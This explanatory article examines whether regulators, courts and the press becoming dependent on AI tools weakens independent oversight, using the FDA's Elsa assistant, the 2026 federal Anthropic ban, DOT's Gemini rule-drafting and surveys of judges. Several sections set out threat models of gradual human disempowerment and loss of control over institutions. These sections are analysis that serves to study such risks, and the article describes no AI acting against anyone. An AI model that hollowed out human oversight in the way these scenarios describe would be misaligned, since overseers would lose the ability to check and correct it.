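# Dependence of regulators, courts and the press on AI tools as a threat to independent oversight

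## What independent oversight requires, and the case that AI tools weaken it

Independent oversight means that powerful organizations are checked by people who do not answer to them. In democracies, regulators, courts and the press (together called oversight bodies here) do much of this work. All of them have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to search documents, summarize evidence and draft text. The companies that make the underlying AI systems are among the organizations that these bodies must oversee.

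The case that this dependence is dangerous draws on AI safety researchers, notably Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could slowly lose influence over their own institutions without any single disaster. It also draws on legal scholars who have asked how AI affects the institutions themselves. Hartzog and Silbey (2025) give the bleakest answer, in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. Together, this work suggests that AI could do gradual harm while weakening the people whose job is to notice it.

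### Who checks whom

Regulators are public agencies with authority over an industry or a type of conduct. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug may go on sale, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues companies that deceive consumers. Such agencies can usually impose penalties and demand internal company documents that outsiders do not see. Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case. The defendant is often the government, since a business or citizen harmed by an agency's rule can ask a judge to strike it down. Journalists cannot compel anyone to cooperate, but they choose their own subjects and do not need a complaint or a statute to start work.

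Regulators, courts and the press can catch one another's failures. An agency that goes easy on an industry may be sued or exposed in the press, and judges publish their reasons, which higher courts review and reporters read. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, already reports warnings from former federal officials that courts may overturn US government actions associated with AI. Court review works as it should as long as the judge, or the lawyer who challenges the rule, can find the fault without relying on the same software.

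### Institutional, epistemic and practical independence

When people call an agency independent, they usually mean that a politician cannot dismiss its head at will. This institutional independence depends on who appoints, pays and can fire the overseer, and it can disappear in a day. President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overturned a 1935 precedent, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* recounts. The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

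An overseer has epistemic independence when its information and its mistakes are separate from those of the organization it oversees. A bank examiner who sees only the figures the bank chose to hand over lacks it, regardless of who employs the examiner. An examiner with practical independence has the skill to read the accounts and say what is wrong with them without asking the bank to explain. The Slaughter ruling took away the FTC commissioners' job security but did not change what their staff knew.

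Conversely, a judge may be safe from dismissal and still have no separate view of the case. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who sentences a defendant for fraud to much longer than the prosecutor recommended. The judge explains that an AI system calculates the optimal prison term, by a method that nobody can know but that the judge considers reliable. The court's institutional independence is intact, but if the system is wrong, the judge is wrong too and has no way to find out. Although this example is hypothetical, some courts do use algorithmic scores in bail and sentencing decisions.

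According to the argument below, slow harm calls for overseers with an independent vantage point, meaning they can notice and judge a problem without relying on the information, tools or goodwill of those they oversee. Job security makes overseers less dependent on that goodwill but does little to reduce their dependence on the information and tools.

### The tools and their makers

Many current AI tools are built on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that can support many different products. A court's research assistant and a newsroom's summarizer may use the same model under different brand names. A vendor is a company that supplies either the finished tool or the underlying model, so an agency can depend on an AI developer it has no contract with.

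These models sometimes hallucinate, presenting false content as fact, such as a scientific study that nobody carried out or a court case that nobody heard. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, in Digital Journal, 2026) describes lawyers and self-represented litigants who had filed documents containing hallucinations, most often after using chatbots. An invented case is easy to expose because anyone can look it up. For an overseer, a summary that omits the one awkward paragraph in a company's filing may be a worse error, because it contains nothing false to look up.

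Reliance means acting on a tool's output without checking it in full, and most office work involves some of it. Dependence is a stronger condition, in which a body could no longer do its work adequately if it lost the tool or could not trust it. An agency may rely on AI every day and still be able to manage without it. The argument that AI tools weaken oversight holds only if oversight bodies are dependent in this sense.

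### Gradual loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect harm that oversight bodies would find hard to see. Most earlier writers on catastrophic AI risk imagined a sudden event, in which an AI system escapes control or someone uses one as a weapon. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe human influence declining slowly, without any such event.

They begin by asking why economies, cultures and states mostly serve people tolerably well. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but they think the larger part is that these systems cannot run without people. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. States that depend on oil revenue have less reason to do so, and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order.

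AI that can do the work of taxpayers, officials and police removes the state's need for them. Competition speeds this change, since a company that insists on careful human review may lose to one that does not, and states face similar pressure from other states. Even if no AI system seeks power and each does what its owner asked, society as a whole may drift away from what people want. Changes in one part of society then spread to others, as when companies that have grown rich from AI spend money to shape regulation and public opinion. In the worst case, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which the paper describes as an existential catastrophe.

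Their description of a government partway through this process bears most directly on oversight. In it, elections still take place and oversight boards still meet, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The decisions have become too complex for people to review meaningfully, and any review may depend on more AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that each decision to delegate may be reasonable, while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions and can leave formal authority in place without real influence.

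Kulveit and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the separate parts of society would restrain one another. Institutions can influence each other for bad ends as readily as for good ones; the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Relying on one institution to make up for another's weakness also makes people more dependent on the one that remains. If the state distributes the wealth that AI produces, for instance, citizens who have lost their economic leverage also come to depend on the state. Finally, the incentives to adopt AI affect every institution at once. This last reply seems the most serious for oversight bodies, because short-staffed agencies, crowded courts and shrinking newsrooms all have similar reasons to buy similar products.

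Slow change is also harder to notice than an accident. A plane crash has a date, a place and victims, and investigators and reporters arrive within hours. A lawsuit needs a claimant with a definite injury, an enforcement action needs a breach of some rule, and a news story generally needs an event. Gradual change may provide none of these. If officials each year accepted a little more AI-drafted analysis without altering it, no single year's increase would be a scandal, and after ten years few people in the office would remember what the unassisted analysis looked like. Kulveit and colleagues add that society lacks external reference points for judging how well its large systems serve people, and that economic growth could mask the loss of influence. People have never lived in a society that did not need them, so they may not recognize the early signs of one.

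This argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels, and its authors list measuring disempowerment as work still to do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that disempowerment scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection matters for scenarios where AI replaces people in almost every role. It matters much less for oversight, which even today's tools could weaken if enough people trusted them too much. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a nearer stage, in which people compete with teams made up of a human and an AI assistant before they compete with AI systems directly. Such teams may win because they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less well than unassisted work would. For example, a reporter who files five AI-assisted stories a day may displace a colleague who files one without AI.

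### Why institutions might weaken from within

Kulveit and colleagues focus mostly on outside pressures on institutions, while Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, focus on what happens among the people inside them. They define an institution as the shared norms and rules of a field such as law or journalism, which courts and newspapers put into practice. In their view, an institution lasts because people pass on its skills, argue about its rules and adapt both to new circumstances. They argue that AI systems, by design, erode expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people from one another.

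Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI systems create problems for an organization's expertise whether they get things right or wrong. When a system is right, the people who used to do the work lose practice and standing, and the organization loses the training that happens when one employee hands a job to the next. When it is wrong, someone has to find and repair the error, or it spreads. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the gradual loss of human ability through overdependence on AI "enfeeblement", and notes that people also lose advocates inside organizations when software takes over judgments that staff used to make.

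Hartzog and Silbey argue that automation harms decisions by removing the moments at which somebody might object. They recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a computer error. In routine oversight, a junior examiner might similarly refuse to sign off on a file. An AI system has no career to risk and, they say, no impulse to challenge a superior. Isolation makes the problem worse, because colleagues who consult a machine instead of each other argue less and learn less from their arguments. They add that good reporting takes the courage to ask questions that powerful people would prefer not to answer, and that AI systems come from some of the most powerful companies in the world.

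Hartzog and Silbey conclude that AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions, even when it works as its makers intended. They also discuss the milder view of Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson that AI can make a bureaucracy more transparent as long as named people stay accountable and staff can verify that the system works. Hartzog and Silbey answer that people under pressure to save time and money will not maintain these safeguards. Their conclusion depends heavily on that prediction.

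Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI as it does work with institutions as they ought to work. For somebody who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help at all. Paul Horwitz, who describes the exchange in a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, finds the objection somewhat beside the point because he thinks the strength of Hartzog and Silbey's article is its attention to norms and practices over output. But he also suspects that AI is speeding up an institutional decline that had already begun.

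Perlman's question is a strong one when applied to oversight. An agency with ten thousand unread filings has no independent view of their contents, so software that reads them badly may still be an improvement. But the comparison does not justify every use, because an agency that once read its filings and has forgotten how is worse off than before. Whether AI strengthens or weakens an overseer therefore depends on the task and on what the staff could do before, and the phrase "death sentence" does not account for these differences.

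### The argument, premise by premise

The case that AI tools threaten independent oversight can now be stated in full:

1. Correcting slow harm from AI requires an independent vantage point.
2. Oversight bodies are becoming dependent on AI tools.
3. Those tools share errors with the systems and firms that the bodies oversee.
4. Staff will not reliably catch the errors, and will become less able to do so over time.
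5. Commercial ties to AI companies weaken the will to look.
6. So slow harm from AI could go unnoticed or uncorrected.

The first premise would be false if AI companies used their own data, on their own initiative, to find and fix the harms their products cause. It would also be false if the people harmed could always recognize the harm and force a correction without expert help. This is true of some harms, but the premise is most convincing for the diffuse harms that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

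The second premise, dependence, would be refuted if an oversight body switched off its AI tools for a month and still did adequate work. Counting users cannot settle the question, and neither can showing dependence in minor tasks, because a court can need AI to schedule hearings without losing its judgment.

The third premise fails if the overseer's tools make different mistakes from the systems it oversees. Researchers call the degree to which mistakes overlap "error correlation". Buying from a second vendor helps only if the second model makes different mistakes, and even shared mistakes matter only when they conceal something. Misreading handwriting is a nuisance, but consistently underrating a certain kind of complaint could hide a problem from both the company and its regulator.

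The fourth premise contains two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The claim about the present is false if staff catch the errors that matter under ordinary deadlines and workloads. The claim about the future is false if staff keep their skills while using the tools, or if training makes up for lost practice. Better tools alone would not settle either claim. Rarer errors would do less total damage, but they would also give checkers less reason to stay alert.

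The fifth premise, about commercial ties, would be false if oversight bodies examined their suppliers and paying partners as hard as they examine anyone else. The fear is that these ties lead to regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to favour the interests of the industry it oversees, and to something similar in newsrooms that take money from AI companies. A contract alone doesn't prove either, and one would need to find investigations that were dropped, softened or never begun because of it.

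The third and fourth premises need each other, because shared errors do little damage if staff catch them, and careless staff do less damage if a court or newspaper with different blind spots is likely to catch what they missed. The fifth premise leads to the same result separately, since a regulator may see a problem and prefer not to pursue it. The conclusion is only that harm *could* escape correction. Even if every premise is true, a university researcher, a foreign regulator or a whistleblower might still raise the alarm. A single newspaper whose reporters investigate for themselves might be enough for the harm to be noticed, though correcting it would still take a regulator or a court able to judge whether the newspaper was right.

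## How far regulatory agencies depend on AI tools

Regulators' use of AI is easy to show, but the argument's second premise requires that they could not manage without it, which is much harder to show. US federal agencies offer some direct evidence, because they publish lists of their AI uses and because a political dispute in 2026 abruptly cut many of them off from one vendor's products. These agencies use AI widely and rely on it for some important work. The dispute did not force them to work without AI altogether, so it did not show whether they could. The clearest sign of growing dependence is at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is making its AI assistant the main way to access the agency's own records.

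### A test for dependence

A regulatory agency depends on a chatbot if its inspectors could no longer examine safety files adequately without it. An inspector might use the chatbot to tidy up an email, or rely on its summary of a safety file, without the agency becoming dependent on it.

Taking away one AI model while similar ones remain available shows only whether an agency depends on a particular vendor. To find out whether it depends on AI, one has to take away all such tools. Dependence on AI matters more for independent oversight, because an agency that switches from one AI company to another still uses an AI company's product to examine its evidence.

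A short period without AI tools may not show how far an agency depends on them, because staff can put off difficult files for a week but not for a year. The agency also has to measure the quality of the work as well as its speed. An agency that takes twice as long without the tools but finds the same faults has mostly lost convenience. If the law sets a deadline, however, some faults may go unexamined.

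Even a well-run test that withdraws an AI tool from an agency would miss one form of dependence. Staff know when the tool is gone and can go back to the files. If it keeps running but its summaries get worse, nobody tells staff to check the files, so they may keep relying on the summaries.

### What the federal inventory counts

Most US agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases, the specific purposes for which they use AI or plan to. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up 105% from 2024 according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* instead puts the increase at nearly 70%.

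Both figures are correct, but they start from different versions of the 2024 list. The White House's first version, released in December 2024, contained 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, FedScoop reported at the time. Late submissions had raised the total to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies by January 23, 2025, according to the *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compiles. The 69% increase is the better figure because it is measured against this fuller list.

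The growth in AI uses reported by US federal agencies overstates the change in what agencies do. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase came mainly from research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the growth falls to about 51%. Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the 3,611 reported uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

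In another respect the inventory understates AI use, and this matters more for oversight. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report twenty common uses collectively, including writing first drafts, summarizing long reports and searching for agency information. Agencies must still individually report "high-impact" uses, where AI is a principal basis for a consequential decision. A regulator whose examiners all had AI summarize company filings could therefore certify the practice once, without further detail. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more. The inventory also omits the Defense Department, the intelligence services, national security systems and most basic and applied research.

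Most of the AI uses in the 2024 list are not for oversight. The Federal Trade Commission reported six and the Securities and Exchange Commission 28, while the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, reported 229.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, studied eleven agencies' inventories of AI uses in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Their uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, and their AI uses of all kinds nearly doubled, from 571 to 1,110. About 61% of the generative uses supported internal work, such as improving written communications or tracking the status of programmes. More than half of the generative uses were still being planned, bought or developed. Officials at ten of twelve agencies told GAO that existing federal policy, such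 as privacy rules, could obstruct adoption. These agencies were therefore mostly experimenting with generative AI in 2024, and few could have become dependent on it.

*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) found that contractors had worked on 72% of the fully deployed uses in the 2025 inventory for which agencies disclosed an origin. Agencies build many prototypes themselves but seem to need vendors to put a system into service. More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about how the agency controls the risks. OMB asks agencies whether such a use has a "fail-safe" but not whether staff could still do the work by hand, so even a complete inventory would not show how far agencies depend on AI tools.

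### Elsa at the FDA

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant for all its staff that uses a large language model to read, write and summarize. The FDA said at the launch that it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols, the plans for trials on patients, and to identify high-priority targets for inspection. Both tasks are central to the agency's work. According to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, FDA commissioner Marty Makary quoted a reviewer who said that a job of two to three days now took six minutes.

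The first version ran on Claude, Anthropic's model, and an official told RAPS that its public data stopped in April 2024. It also could not access the agency's own files. "FDA does not want to let the Anthropic engineers see our files," a reviewer said in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*.

Later in June, Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, told a conference that when staff worked on documents, Elsa had to give citations and "can't hallucinate". Walsh then clarified to RAPS that this applied when staff used Elsa with a document library that it had to cite. Otherwise, Elsa could hallucinate like any other large language model. Requiring citations mainly guards against invented sources. If Elsa cites a real study but misreports its findings, a reviewer has to open the study to find the error.

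In July three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) repeats one source's remark that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that use of Elsa was voluntary. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, said CNN had taken the FDA's information out of context and led its story with disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version.

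Without an error rate, outsiders could not tell whether the failure the three described was rare or common. Their complaint also casts doubt on the six-minute review. Checking everything Elsa produces would use up much of the time saved, but without those checks the agency is fully relying on Elsa.

Use of Elsa grew anyway. Walsh put it at about 6,000 staff a week in June 2025, and later that year the FDA (2025) reported that more than 70% of staff used it voluntarily. That figure does not distinguish someone who reviews drug applications with Elsa every day from someone who tried it on a memo. The agency then offered all employees optional AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks, for work that included premarket reviews, checking reviews, and inspections. As long as use remains voluntary and a sizeable minority of staff do not use the tools, the FDA presumably still has people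 who can work unaided, though they may not be the people who review drugs.

### When agencies lost Claude

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to drop safeguards against the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its talks with the Defense Department had collapsed. PBS reported that most civilian agencies had to stop at once, while other outlets described a six-month phase-out for all agencies. Many agencies did not wait, including HHS, which cut off its employees' access to Claude the following Monday.

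The order inadvertently tested agencies' dependence, and most had little trouble in the first days. In FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, a Treasury spokesman said that about 100 engineers who had coded with Anthropic's products had switched to alternatives without difficulty. The government's personnel office had barely started using Claude and expected no effect on its work. The State Department had designed its internal chatbot to run on several models, and replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. TechRadar reported that the change left the chatbot with information only up to May 2024. NASA, however, was piloting one Claude chatbot and planning another, and had no clear substitute for either.

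HHS seems to have been less prepared. Its managers told the technology heads of each division to begin contingency planning, with a focus on "understanding dependencies", which suggests that the department did not already know which of its systems needed Claude.

After HHS told employees to stop using Anthropic's Claude, one FDA employee called the model irreplaceable for "serious scientific work", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. The employee said the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts and that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, already included Google's Gemini alongside Claude, and a banner on an internal website announced that Gemini would become its main model. The employee doubted that Gemini could analyse complex study reports as well as Claude. Lawyers writing in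 Clinical Leader (2026) expected such a politically forced change to be faster, less methodical and less transparent than one the agency had planned itself.

The employee's account is the best evidence of dependence from the episode, but it is weak because it is one anonymous person's prediction, made on the day of the ban. The employee expected to lose the work put into prompts and habits, which is a real loss when changing vendor. But FDA reviewers assessed drugs before they had Claude, and the employee did not claim that they had lost the ability to do so without it.

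The interruption was also short. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended the order on March 26, and by April 6 federal workers were learning that they could log back in, according to Swift (2026), in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*. HHS staff got their old conversations back. In August Lin ruled that the government's broad measures against Anthropic were unlawful (FedScoop, 2026, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). Neither decision required any agency to return to Claude, and Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, describes Elsa's move to Gemini as complete.

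The episode is fairly reassuring about dependence on a single vendor. Agencies changed models within days, and those that had planned for several models had the least trouble. It shows almost nothing about dependence on AI itself, because ChatGPT and Gemini stayed available throughout. None of the accounts compares the speed or accuracy of FDA reviews before and after the switch. Most of the agencies they describe do not oversee companies, and all are American, so regulators elsewhere may be more or less exposed.

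The episode showed how little control an agency may have over its own tools. FDA reviewers lost access to Claude because of a dispute over weapons and surveillance that did not involve them. A second interruption followed in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, on security grounds, from using two new Anthropic models. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models for all users, and the restrictions lasted more than two weeks, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The models were only days old, so few people can have depended on them yet, but a regulator that had built its reviews around one would have had no warning.

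A similar interruption would probably disrupt the FDA more today. In May 2026 the agency released Elsa 4.0 and moved more than 40 separate data sources and systems into one platform, called HALO. Staff used to upload documents to Elsa separately for each conversation. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," Walsh said in the FDA's announcement, adding that it would soon become the "main entrée" to the agency's systems.

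Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who may need the agency's files on earlier devices, clinical trial results and injury reports. Finding these used to mean searching several databases, but with HALO, one question to Elsa can cover them all. Athni warns that a retrieval error can now spread through the whole review. A missed injury report would be especially hard to catch.

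The FDA will depend less on Elsa if staff keep another way to access the records and practise using it. Losing Elsa would then slow searches, but it could stop reviews if Elsa had become the only practical means of access. The FDA's announcement doesn't mention a fallback or give error rates for the new version, though it does say that human experts verify all inputs, analysis and use of outputs. Officials have said that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, but they would not rule it out for the future, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

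### Writing safety rules with Gemini

The Department of Transportation writes safety rules for aircraft and gas pipelines. In December 2025, more than 100 of its employees attended a demonstration of how Gemini could draft such rules. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "we want good enough" and that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes. The goal was to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, a process that can now take months or years. ProPublica, a non-profit news organization, revealed the plan, drawing on interviews with six employees and notes of the later meeting.

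In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would actually enter the federal code. The presenter was not very worried about hallucinations, because staff would catch them. Staff said that writing a rule takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared it to giving the job to a high school intern. The department would also have fewer people to check the drafts, after a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees.

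Very little is known about the results. An employee told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished. An earlier experiment, reported in *AI-Generated Regulations* (Raso, 2025), compared a final rule drafted by an AI model with the one DOT had issued. The model's recommendations seemed to follow the number of commenters who supported a position more than the strength of their evidence, and its explanations were thin. It did better at summarizing comments. Models have improved a great deal since then, and current ones may well write fuller explanations. The tendency to favor positions with more supporters would be the more serious fault in a regulator, since a well-funded industry can organize many comments.

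DOT's targets could also create dependence by themselves. If the department began finishing rules in 30 days with Gemini, its staff might still know how to write a rule, but they could not keep to that schedule without the tool. The department would then fail the withdrawal test by its own standard.

### Drafting that nobody discloses

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must respond to significant public comments and explain its decision, and a court can strike down a rule that fails this standard. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that AI drafting may escape this check, according to a summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). To challenge an agency for improper use of AI, a litigant has to know which rules AI helped to write, but agencies do not acknowledge using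 AI in specific cases, and AI-generated text can pass undetected. Courts also start from a "presumption of regularity", the assumption that officials have done their duty properly.

Dooling accepts that the public never knew which officials had written a given rule. This may have been tolerable while people could assume that the agency controlled the writing. Agencies' use of contractors had already weakened that assumption, and in Dooling's view AI "undermines it completely". A litigant could learn from OMB's inventory that an agency drafts with AI, but not which rules it drafted that way, because first drafts are among the uses that agencies may certify collectively.

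One reply is that litigants do not need to know who or what drafted a rule, because a court can reject a bad reason regardless of who wrote it. This works if the fault is visible in the text, but less well if the preamble, which explains the rule, reads smoothly although no official thought the problem through. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, points out that the legal procedure treats written text as a sign of intellectual engagement, which is a poor assumption once text takes almost no effort to produce. The post also concedes that human drafters may be no more open-minded, since agencies often become attached to a proposal long before the public comments on it.

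Agencies also have a reason to keep quiet about using AI. A judge who already doubts an agency's reasoning might rule against it on learning that it had relied on AI, according to another post on Notice & Comment. The former officials warned that courts may overturn AI-assisted rules, and an agency can reduce that risk by not disclosing its use of AI.

The opposing case starts from the fact that agencies have long used outside help and often need it. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter found that using contractors to help write rules risks conflicts of interest, poorer reasoning and a gradual hollowing out of the agency, but they acknowledged that some agencies lack the staff to manage otherwise. Ascher (2026) makes a similar case for AI in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. Senior officials have always delegated work to fallible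 juniors, the paper argues, and a model can do a good junior's work, such as surveying the literature, arguing against a proposal or sorting comments.

Ascher argues that an agency should not use AI where checking the answer would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but can hardly check a claim that it is consistent with every relevant precedent. Summaries of thousands of comments may not meet this condition. Ascher suggests that agencies could test a model on the comments from an old rulemaking and compare the results with their own analysis. They should also generate no more text than their staff have time to review. An agency that kept to these limits would still be able to judge the AI's output, although it might struggle with the volume of work if it lost the tool.

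Dooling and Ascher agree that AI has good uses in government, but they disagree about how much a human reviewer can put right. Ascher thinks genuine review by staff can make substantial AI assistance acceptable. Dooling thinks a "human in the loop" falls well short of what agencies owe the public on significant rules, because these involve choices between values that officials should make themselves. Neither position supports DOT's plan. Ascher recommends "extreme skepticism" towards any proposal to automate most of the work on a rulemaking task, since a draft that takes 20 minutes to produce may take weeks to check properly. If the department publishes its AI-drafted aviation rule, challengers will not be able to find out whether anyone spent weeks checking it unless the department reveals how it wrote the rule.

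## How judges use AI and what the rules forbid

A company that challenges an AI-drafted safety rule will take its case to a judge, whose chambers may also use AI. Most US federal judges who answered a December 2025 survey had tried AI in their work, but fewer than one in four used it every week, and hardly any said it drafted their rulings. Courts therefore look less dependent on AI than the FDA does, but their exposure is harder to see. The legal research services they already use now include AI features, which make mistakes, and a judge may not know when a clerk or intern has consulted a chatbot.

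### What counts as delegating judgment

Judges have long had help from clerks, who look up cases and often write first drafts. This help leaves the judge to decide the questions that the law assigns to judges. A judge delegates judgment by adopting a person's or a tool's answer to one of those questions without reaching it independently.

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court had to apply this distinction to a ruling by an arbitrator, a private decision-maker who settles a dispute in place of a court. The arbitrator had dismissed a claim in an award that cited five sources that did not exist: three court cases, an academic article and an earlier arbitral award (Gowling WLG, *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*). The court annulled the award, finding that the invented cases were central to the arbitrator's reasoning (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026, *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral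 award due to fictitious authorities*). Using AI was not in itself the fault, but in the court's view the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*).

The tasks that a judge might give to an AI tool can be ranked by how much judgment goes with them:

1. **Transcription.** The tool turns speech or handwriting into text, which anyone can compare with the original.
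2. **Summary.** The tool condenses filings or testimony and so chooses what to leave out.
3. **Research.** The tool looks for relevant statutes and cases. The judge can open each case it finds but cannot see the ones it missed.
4. **Drafting reasons.** The tool writes the explanation for a ruling. If the judge has not yet decided, a fluent draft may settle the matter.
5. **Deciding.** The tool picks the outcome, and the judge adopts it.

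Low-ranked tasks can still affect the result. One judge in the survey had heard from a colleague about an AI transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. But drafting may involve little delegation if the judge decides the case first and then checks that the draft gives the judge's real reasons.

### What judges say they do

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to 502 judges, chosen at random from the 1,738 active federal judges in the types of court they studied. Of the 112 who answered, about 62% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly.

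The judges preferred products made for lawyers. Some 38% had used the AI research features of Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, and 29% had used ChatGPT. Only one judge had used Claude. When the survey asked about tasks, research came well ahead of everything else:

| Task | Judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting letters, emails or articles | 7.3% |
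| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other case documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other case documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The 1.8% is two of the 110 judges who answered this question, and the survey did not ask what they meant by using AI to "make decisions".

Some answers were inconsistent. Fifteen judges named an AI tool they used, in three cases weekly, and then ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and 40% said that others in chambers used it for research. Several admitted that they did not know what their staff did with AI. One described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version, which cited eleven cases, ten of them fake.

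A third of the judges permitted AI in chambers, a fifth formally prohibited it, and 18% discouraged it without a ban. Another 24% had no official policy. These labels are imprecise, since one judge who "formally prohibited" AI still let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. Most judges had also received no training. 45.5% said that court administrators had offered none, and 15.7% were unsure. Three quarters of those who were offered training took it.

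Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at about nine percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error, not the effect of the 390 judges who did not reply. The share of AI users in the whole sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those judges used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. The true share is presumably far from both extremes, but judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, and judges who use it quietly may have been less likely. Only six appeals court judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts. The study did not include state judges, who hear most American cases.

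Researchers for a National Center for State Courts report interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states. All 13 used generative AI, but the researchers had chosen them as early adopters, so the finding does not show how common AI use is among judges. Even these judges were cautious. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, they used AI mainly to plan training events, draft speeches and transcribe meeting notes. Some had it summarize filings or suggest questions for a hearing. A few drafted opinions with it, but only after they had decided the case. Several had given up on AI for legal research, the most common use in the federal survey, because checking the results took as much time as the tool saved. The report came from a partnership with the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells AI research tools to courts.

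Some judges go further and use AI to draft rulings. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who uses AI for the first drafts of some orders. Xavier Rodriguez, a Texas district judge and co-author of the federal survey, wrote 130 pages of findings by hand and, after they were public, had an AI tool draft findings for the same case. He estimated that the parties could have had their answer in two months instead of ten.

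This use of AI does not amount to dependence. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that chambers had suffered no great disadvantage from avoiding AI, and the 38% who had never used it could evidently decide cases without it. But if courts began to schedule their work around two months instead of ten, they would run the same risk as the Department of Transportation with its 30-day target.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

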